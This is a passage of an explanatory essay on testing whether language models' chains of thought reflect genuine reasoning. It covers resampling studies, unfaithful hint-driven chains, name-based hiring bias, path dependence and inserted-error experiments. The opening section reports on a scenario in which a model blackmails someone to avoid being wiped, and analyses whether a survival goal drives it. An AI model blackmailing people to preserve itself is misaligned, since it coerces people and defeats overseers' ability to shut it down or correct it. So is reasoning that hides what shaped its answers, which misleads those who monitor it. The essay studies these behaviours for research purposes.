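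This is good evidence that the statement "My primary goal is survival" did little to cause the blackmail, but weaker evidence about whether a goal of survival did. Every continuation still starts from a prompt that includes the planned wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to pursue its goals. A survival goal could therefore still influence the model after the statement is removed. To test the goal itself, researchers could change the emails so that nobody plans to wipe Alex, and see whether the planning sentences become less common.

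Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a null finding and that their method doesn't look inside the model. They still consider it suggestive, because a model facing a complicated decision often has to write down its goals to use them. They also added statements of self-preservation to the chains, which had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail.

### Sentences the model would not have written

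Researchers had often tested chains of thought by inserting their own sentences. Macar and colleagues suspected that such *off-policy* text gives misleading results, and compared it with *on-policy* text, which the model could plausibly have produced at that point. They tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that, for example, expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from another chain of thought, written by the same model or a different one. To get on-policy sentences, they resampled at the chosen position and kept the sentences that had the intended meaning.

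The off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little on average, while the on-policy ones had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail in some cases. The immediate effects differed less. Models ignored 11% of the on-policy sentences and 25% to 28% of the off-policy ones, but they changed their plan immediately at similar rates, 67% for on-policy sentences and 62% to 65% for off-policy ones. Models seem to have often reacted to an off-policy sentence and then drifted back to the original plan.

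On-policy text had no advantage on mathematics problems, where models ignored 32% of their own resampled sentences but only 9% of the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does.

The content of the sentences could also explain part of the difference. A typical handwritten sentence was "But wait, is this really the right approach?" One of the resampled sentences was "However, that's speculative", which came just after the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. A specific objection to the last idea is likely to have more effect than a general one, whoever writes it. A fairer test would compare the same specific objection in the model's usual wording and in someone else's.

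In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Macar and colleagues suggest that a model discounts an inserted sentence because it registers the sentence as "not me" or "not relevant". Other research supports the second explanation more than the first. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that someone might have edited their reasoning and asked whether anyone had. The models usually did only modestly better than chance, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the chain or replaced all of it with another model's. They were also no better at spotting edits to their own chains than to other models' chains. But when told that someone had inserted a sentence and asked where, they located it in 43% to 90% of cases on one set of questions if the sentence was irrelevant.

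Some newer models may recognise their own text better. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which the researchers had sometimes replaced a whole assistant reply, rather than a sentence in a chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced reply as more likely to have been tampered with than an original one about 80% of the time. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement. Neither study gives much reason to accept the "not me" explanation, but neither rules it out, since a model's continuation could reflect a mismatch that the model can't report.

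Inserted text that the model didn't write can also strongly affect its answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model in a small maze. The researchers interrupted its reasoning, added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct, and made it move immediately. The model always took the suggested move when its eventual choice had a probability below 70%, and still did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the move in fewer than 10% of cases.

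This model had no chance to reconsider, whereas the models in the blackmail experiment could keep reasoning and correct themselves. Foreign text may therefore have a strong immediate effect that later reasoning cancels. If so, the small effects of handwritten sentences don't show that a chain of thought has no influence on the answer.

### Influences the text doesn't mention

A chain of thought can also leave out something that affected the answer. If a prompt says "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", a model may choose B more often without mentioning the professor. Researchers call such a chain of thought *unfaithful*. The model may accept the hint at once and then invent an argument for it, or the hint may slightly affect many steps of the reasoning.

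Macar and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint made it at least ten percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, supplied the first sentence of the chain, and let it continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

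The more of the chain Macar and colleagues supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the hint had been removed. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Chains written with the hint also contained "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider. The researchers call this "nudged" reasoning and regard it as biased but genuine, partly because hints leave a model's answer unchanged more than 80% of the time.

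Some rise was inevitable because the researchers had selected chains that ended in the hinted answer, and the last sentences of such a chain practically state it. In *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, the blogger intentionallydense reanalysed 28 of the questions and found that the hinted answer's average share rose from 30% with none of the chain to 99% with all of it. The blogger then gave the same chains to two smaller models, and the share rose from about 30% to 93% in one and 77% in the other. Unhinted chains that led to the correct answer influenced these two models about as much. The size of the rise therefore mostly shows that models follow the reasoning they receive. The fact that the rise was gradual is more informative, because it is evidence against the idea that a single lie in the chain decides the answer.

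The experiment also suggests that the hint affected which considerations the model wrote down, and that those considerations then affected its answer. A juror who dislikes the defendant may notice only the incriminating evidence and convict because of it. That evidence is the juror's reason for the verdict, in the sense of the basing relation, even though the dislike explains why the juror noticed no other evidence. An unfaithful chain of thought can likewise contain the model's real reasons but omit what made the model choose them.

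Hiring decisions show a similar pattern. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, changing only the name on each of eight résumés. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in this task. But sentences that appeared more often for candidates with stereotypically Black female names than for those with White male names tended to raise the chance of an interview (a correlation of 0.25). Differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect across the eight résumés, though the result was statistically significant for only five.

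In an experiment by Du and colleagues, a cue in the prompt seemed to almost settle a small model's answer before it began reasoning. The model read 100 accounts of personal disputes, each written by someone widely agreed to be in the wrong. When the prompt contained a cue suggesting otherwise, the model gave the answer the cue suggested 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the cue. At least one reasoning step was consequential in 58% of the chains written without the cue, but in only 15% of those written with it.

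The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also resampled differently. Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt, so it could influence every continuation regardless of the reasoning text. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so it could influence continuations only through that text. The same chain of thought might therefore appear to have little effect in the first test and a large effect in the second.

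### When influence and reasons come apart

A step with no measured effect on the answer may still have been part of the model's reasoning. Lewis discussed a case that shows why. Two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, doesn't fire. The first assassin clearly caused the death, even though the second would have killed the dictator if the first had not fired.

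A chain of thought can work in the same way. Suppose a model asked whether 1,003 is prime tries 17, finds that it is a factor and answers "no". Suppose also that the model always ends with a check that would have found the factor. Removing the trial of 17 then leaves the answer unchanged, although in the actual run the trial produced the answer and was a good reason for it. Du and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which the model solves a logic problem correctly from every point in its chain. Each step may be logically necessary, but none has any advantage, because the model was always going to take it.

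Lewis dealt with the assassins by tracing a chain of dependence through intermediate events. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second assassin has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, which depends on the first assassin. This solution is less reliable for language models because the backup remains available. If a researcher deletes the line "17 × 59 = 1,003" just before the answer, the model can still recalculate the product. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) similarly reports that when researchers cut a chain just before the step with the largest jump in the answer's probability, the model often still reached the same answer from the remaining text.

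One way round the problem is to disable the backup. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each step twice by slightly changing the numbers in it. In one test the earlier steps are intact, and in the other their numbers are wrong too. The first test measures whether the model needs the step, and the second whether the step can lead it to the answer without support. The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two effects:

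TTS = ½ ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered| )

A model might find the factor 17 and then multiply 17 by 59 again to check. Altering the check might lower the probability of "no" by only 2 points if the earlier steps are intact, but by 70 points if they are altered too. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.36, whereas the first test alone would have suggested that the check had almost no effect.

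Many steps have almost no effect even by this more generous measure. On a standard set of mathematics problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps "decorative". Some of them may still matter, because the altered text is off-policy and the model has to answer immediately after the step. For example, a sentence that sets up a later calculation could score close to zero because the model has to answer before doing that calculation.

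Nor can we safely infer from a sentence's large effect that it was the model's reason. In the résumé experiment, saying that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 points on one résumé. Being bilingual is hardly a reason to reject someone, and the sentence may have made the model more inclined to list things unrelated to the job. On the same résumé, even "Hmm.", which gives no reason to reject anyone, lowered the chance by 1.4 points.

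A stated reason can have the opposite effect to the one its content suggests. On four of the eight résumés, "So maybe he's overqualified" was among the sentences that most raised the chance of an interview, by 1.0 to 1.3 points. These effects are small and may partly be noise, but they also depend on what the model would otherwise have written. If the likely alternative was a firmer "he's too senior", then "maybe he's overqualified" can raise the chance of an interview by comparison, even though it is still a reason against one.

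To find out whether overqualification was a reason for a rejection, researchers would have to change what the sentence says, as with the factorisation of 1,003. For example, they could replace the sentence with a remark that the candidate's experience is at the right level. Removing the sentence can show whether it affected the decision, but not whether its meaning did.

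## Telling reasoning apart from path-dependent generation

Suppose researchers have shown that a model answered "1,003 is not prime" because of the content of the line "17 × 59 = 1,003". That run contains a good reason for its answer. But in a run where the model stopped testing divisors at 13, it would have answered that 1,003 is prime, and the two runs differ only because of random sampling. To find out whether the model itself reasons about such questions, we need to know how much its answers depend on the premises and how much they depend on the text the sampler happened to produce.

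### Measuring path dependence

*Path dependence* is the degree to which the final answer depends on which earlier text happened to be sampled. One way to put a number on it is to cut a model's runs at some point and compare two rates of agreement:

path dependence = Pr(two continuations of one prefix agree) − Pr(two separate runs agree)

Two separate runs of the 1,003 question agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). After the fork, two continuations of the same prefix always agree, so the path dependence is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. In the mill example, both agreement rates are 58% until the sampler draws the answer, so the path dependence is zero up to that point. With two possible answers, the measure equals twice the variance between prefixes. It also works with more than two answers.

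Path dependence can be large on hard problems. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) made models continue from the openings of other runs on the same problems. Openings from runs that ended in a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27.5%, in a 14-billion-parameter model on a mathematics competition. Openings from successful runs raised accuracy by up to 20.2%. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad opening helped little.

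Path dependence is a fault when a question has a single right answer and the premises fix it. The factors of 1,003 don't depend on the sampler's random number, so the model's answer shouldn't either. It is fine for earlier text to decide an open choice, such as what to name a ship in a story, or which method to use. Instead of dividing by primes, a model could notice that 1,003 = 38² − 21², which factors as (38 − 21) × (38 + 21), or 17 × 59. If some runs do this and others use trial division, the method is path dependent but the answer need not be. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that reasoning about school mathematics problems runs much longer when it begins with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First", even when the researchers choose the opening word. The extra length may waste computing time, but it isn't an error.

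Low path dependence doesn't guarantee reasoning. A program that always prints "not prime" has no path dependence, and neither does the model in the mill example. That model's flaw is outputting a date without any grounds.

### A proof from one attempt in three

The Erdős–Sós conjecture says that a network with enough links must contain every tree of a given size, where a tree is a connected network without loops. For example, if six different pairs among ten people shake hands, somebody must shake hands with two people. Five pairs wouldn't be enough, because the ten could pair off. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved the full conjecture, which was still open in August 2026, in one of three attempts. The model wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program confirmed that the proof established the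 right statement without extra assumptions.

The proof is valid however the model found it, and the two failed attempts don't change that. One success in three attempts is weak evidence about the model's reliability, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But the failed attempts didn't contradict the successful one. They produced no accepted proof, and people don't think less of a mathematician's reasoning because two earlier attempts at a problem failed.

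Luck also seems a poor explanation for the overall results. GPT-6 Astra settled five of the benchmark's 68 conjectures at least once, succeeding in 14 of 20 attempts on those five. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. It settled one conjecture in all six attempts, which would almost never happen if every attempt had the same chance of success, about 7%. Success must depend mostly on the problem, although budgets and set-ups varied between attempts.

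The checker accounts for some of the success, because the model could test its work in Lean as it went along and discard whatever failed. The model and checker together may therefore be more reliable than the model alone. Still, the successful attempt took 20 hours and cost $363. A blind search through possible proofs would not have succeeded in that time, so the model must have been good at finding promising steps.

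Judging a reasoner also requires knowing about its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the results OpenAI released that October covered 372 open problems out of about 4,000 posed. That ratio matters for estimating the model's ability, but it doesn't affect whether any one proof is valid.

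### Four explanations of a right answer

A model's right answer could have come about in at least four ways:

- Recall: the model reproduces an answer from its training text. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact reproduction of text seen before, which typically works only if the question's wording has barely changed.
- Early choice: the model favours an answer before working it out, then writes reasons to fit.
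- Path-following: the answer follows from whatever text the sampler produced, sound or unsound.
- Derivation: the model reaches the answer by steps that support it, and would have answered differently if the premises had supported something else.

Four tests could help tell reasoning apart from path-dependent generation. For the 1,003 question, researchers could compare branches that use trial division with branches that use the difference of squares. They could change the number to 1,009, which is prime, or insert the false line "17 leaves a remainder" into the chain of thought. They could also ask whether 1,003 chairs can stand in 17 equal rows, since the answer follows from the factorisation.

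| Explanation | Branches that take different routes | Changed premise | Inserted error | Consequences of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Agree | Old answer persists | Model returns to the remembered answer | Model accepts familiar ones and may miss others |
| Early choice | Agree if the prompt fixes the choice | Answer changes only if the first impression does | Model returns to its favoured answer, right or wrong | Model explains away those that don't fit |
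| Path-following | Often disagree | Answer depends on the text sampled | Model follows the error | Model accepts them in this branch but may deny them in another |
| Derivation | Agree | Answer changes to the new right one | Model finds and corrects the error | Model accepts them or withdraws the answer |

These predictions are about one answer to one question. A model might recall a theorem and derive the rest of its answer, or it might derive its answers in arithmetic but recall them in history.

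### Agreement between branches

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, cut chains of thought at many points and resampled the rest, usually 128 times from each point. They define the *stability* of a prefix as the share of continuations that reach the same answer as the original run. Right answers did not necessarily have higher stability than wrong ones, and some models seemed to settle on a wrong answer very early. Their curves come from two small, old models and illustrate the pattern without measuring how common it is. Still, they show that continuations of the same prefix can agree because they share a mistake.

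Bachmann and colleagues also track a prefix's *potential*, the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. In some chains it stayed below 5% until just before the end, which they take as a sign of a lucky guess. On a set of competition problems, this happened in 20% of the correct chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and in none from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. In one case, a small model output the correct answer, "80", along with a statement that its reasoning hadn't established it.

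They also prove that among runs that end correctly, the average potential never falls as the text grows, and they connect this with the idea that a chain of thought accumulates evidence. However, a rising average is not a sign of reasoning, because the proof relies only on Bayes' theorem and on the selection of successful runs. It applies equally to a program that tosses three coins and answers with the majority.

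Separate runs are better evidence than continuations of one run. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) explains that repeated readings of one chain share most of their history and so tend to repeat the same mistakes, while a majority of independent runs can correct a mistake in one of them. Majority voting, which researchers introduced in 2022 under the name self-consistency, applies this idea by running a model several times and keeping the most common answer. On the 1,003 question, a vote among eleven runs would be right 92% of the time, versus 70% for one run. But if only 30% of runs were right, the vote would be right just 8% of the time. For the date of the mill, a vote among eleven runs would produce a more stable answer but no better grounds for believing it.

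Voting can also hide how unstable a model is. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured how often a model solved a problem in all sixteen runs. By that measure, DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 81.1% when it answered each problem once, always taking the top-ranked token.

More recent methods compare the reasoning as well as the answers. *Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026) has a model review several solutions, briefly check the steps they share and focus on where they disagree. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) merges steps from many runs into one graph. In one example, two answers each came from five runs, and the method chose the one whose supporting steps appeared in more runs.

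Agreement between samples is stronger evidence of reasoning when they reach the same conclusion by different arguments. After a quick look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that GPT-6 Astra's four proofs of one conjecture contained three distinct arguments, as did its six disproofs of another. It is informative that every attempt succeeded and that they used several arguments, but not that the verdicts agreed, since Lean would never accept both a proof and a disproof. The mathematicians who posed the question that the model settled with disproofs had suspected the opposite answer, so a model that repeated what people had written would have reached the wrong one.

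Samples that reach an answer in different ways can still share an error. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) describes a problem that Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered with −100,000 in every sample, when the correct answer was +100,000. The solutions used different strategies, but all of them counted five negations where there were six. Runs of one model are sampled independently but use the same weights, so a weakness in the weights can affect them all.

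### Changed premises

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant is more likely to win by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes an altered version in which the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching. Recall of the standard answer would easily explain this, though the models could also have misread the altered rules.

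*MemoReason* (2026) makes the comparison on a larger scale. Nine models answered questions about documents that named either real entities or fictitious replacements. When the replacement changed the right answer, all nine did significantly worse with the fictitious documents. When the answer stayed the same, the change in score ranged from a 6-point drop to a 1.5-point rise. If unfamiliar names only made the documents harder to follow, scores should have fallen on both kinds of question. This pattern suggests that the models relied partly on remembered facts, but a lower average doesn't rule out that they derived many of the answers.

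A model can also work out the new answer and then reject it. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity. On one of these, a model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote "100 − |−1| = 20". The arithmetic is wrong, but 20 was the answer to the original problem. Such errors were more common on older problem sets, which have had more time to appear in training text. This suggests that the model recalled the original answer, but a reversed problem usually includes that answer as a given, so the model may have copied it from the prompt.

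The same test could reveal more about GPT-6 Astra's proof. The Erdős–Sós conjecture would be false if it required one link fewer, just as five handshakes among ten people aren't enough. A model that understood its own proof should be able to point to the step that needs the extra link.

### Inserted errors

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested recovery from errors in nine open models. They took problems that all nine had solved, including 600 from mathematics competitions, and altered each model's correct chain of thought at one of five points. Sometimes they added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and sometimes a paragraph from Wikipedia. They then sampled eight continuations. On most problems, at least five of the eight still reached the right answer. The larger models did better, and errors near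 the beginning did more harm. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some reasoning of their own between them.

Recovery also depended more on which model continued the text than on which had started it. A small model that took over altered chains from the much stronger QwQ-32B recovered on 67% of problems, about as often as with its own chains. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% when it took over the small model's chains. If the answer depended only on the earlier text, the two models should have recovered about equally often from the same chains.

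After an alteration, models often wrote something like "Wait, that's not quite right", and these doubts faded within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the chain without changing its content, the models expressed doubt about half as often as normal, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models derive their answers, since rewording leaves the argument unchanged. One explanation is that the confident style made the models check less. If so, their reasoning depends on a habit of checking that a change of tone can suppress.

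These results are hard to reconcile with *Well Begun, Half Done*, in which models rarely recovered from a bad opening. The difference may lie in the problems, since a slip on a familiar problem is easier to correct than a flaw in a model's best attempt at a hard one. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that the models could already solve, and another model wrote the errors. In *Well Begun, Half Done*, the openings came from failed runs on hard problems, so they contained the kinds of mistake that models make and fail to correct.

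Using only solved problems also means that recovery isn't evidence that a model derived its answer rather than recalling it or choosing it early. A model that remembered the answer, or had favoured it from the start, would return to it after an interruption too. Recovery also doesn't require a model to recognise that someone has tampered with its text. Models are poor at spotting such edits, and *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* found that they mostly do no better while still reasoning than after finishing.

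Results also depend on how researchers ask for the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models reading a finished chain mostly adopt the answer given there instead of retracing the steps. But when two small models wrote their own chains on school mathematics problems, fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after the first step, and accuracy rose gradually from there. A study that alters a step in a finished chain and finds no effect may therefore have measured copying. To avoid this, researchers have to let the model continue reasoning after the error, as von Recum and colleagues did.

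### Accepting the consequences

A model that never takes a position can't contradict itself. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, show how this can distort a test of consistency. For 204 sets of premises, they asked small models whether the premises entail a statement φ and, separately, whether they entail its negation. With p(φ) and p(¬φ) as the probabilities of answering "yes" to the two questions, they score inconsistency as

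v = max(0, p(φ) + p(¬φ) − 1)

A model that answers "no" to every question gets the best possible inconsistency score, zero. Qwen2.5-3B came close, with an average of 0.025, but it took a position on only 7.4% of the examples. TinyLlama took a position on 79.4% and was inconsistent to some degree on every example. When the premises don't settle the question, answering "no" twice is correct, but Qwen2.5-3B withheld judgment more than 90% of the time whatever the correct verdict was. These models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

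Mohammad and Hasan describe a trade-off between consistency and taking a position. Part of this trade-off comes from their formula, because the score can exceed zero only when the two probabilities sum to more than 1. A good reasoner would avoid the trade-off by saying "yes" exactly once when the premises settle the matter and not at all when they don't.

A test of consistency should first get the model to assert something, then check whether it accepts the consequences. If a model has said that 1,003 isn't prime because 17 divides it, it should agree that 1,003 chairs can stand in 17 equal rows. If it denies this, it has to withdraw one of the two claims. A model that declines to say whether 1,003 is prime has avoided the test and shouldn't count as passing.

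### An experiment to separate the explanations

Some pairs of explanations remain hard to tell apart. Recall and early choice both predict that a model will keep its old answer after a premise changes, as with the answer of 20 in *ReverseMath*. Early choice and derivation make the same predictions when a model's first impression is right and changes with the premises. When every step in a chain is sound, a model that blindly follows its text gives the same answer as one that follows the argument. Inserting an error doesn't fully separate those two, because a sensible reasoner may also trust its earlier steps and carry the error forward.

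An experiment could separate all four explanations by using problems on which each leads to a different answer. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though many people first think of 10 cents. If the total is changed to $1.30, a model that recalls the published answer will say 5 cents. One that goes with its first impression, subtracting $1 from the total, will say 30 cents. A model that works out the problem will say 15 cents, which is correct. To test path-following, researchers could have the model solve a version with a total of $1.50, then insert the line "twice the ball's price is 50 cents" from that solution into its reasoning about the $1.30 version. A model that follows the inserted line will say 25 cents.

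This puzzle would be too easy for current models, so the researchers would need harder problems with the same structure. They would first have the model answer each problem immediately, many times, and keep only problems on which its usual first answer is wrong and differs from the other three. They would then sample perhaps a hundred continuations with the copied line and a hundred without it. Since the line comes from the model's own reasoning on a near-identical problem, its style shouldn't reveal that it was copied.

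The last step addresses a model that reasons but trusts what it has already written. After the model answers, the researchers would ask it to check the answer by a different method, such as adding the two prices. A ball at 25 cents means a bat at $1.25 and a total of $1.50, which is 20 cents too much, so a model that responds to reasons should withdraw its answer. They would also have the model use the second method to solve the problem in a fresh conversation. If the method works there but fails when a wrong answer is already in the text, the earlier text is distorting the check.

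Researchers would have to confirm that the second method is different from the first. *Agent-Conditioned Routing* (2026) offers a counting rule in which each run counts towards only one method, and a method that recurs across runs counts once. Researchers should also look at runs that answer 15 cents without correcting the copied line, since those must have reached the answer by a process the text doesn't show. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether two runs with the same wrong answer made the same basic mistake. This check would help identify runs that reached 25 cents for some other reason.

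The design can't cover questions on which a model's first impression is already right. On those questions, the model would give the same answer in every condition whether it chose the answer early or derived it, so researchers would have to look in the activations for the steps that led to it.
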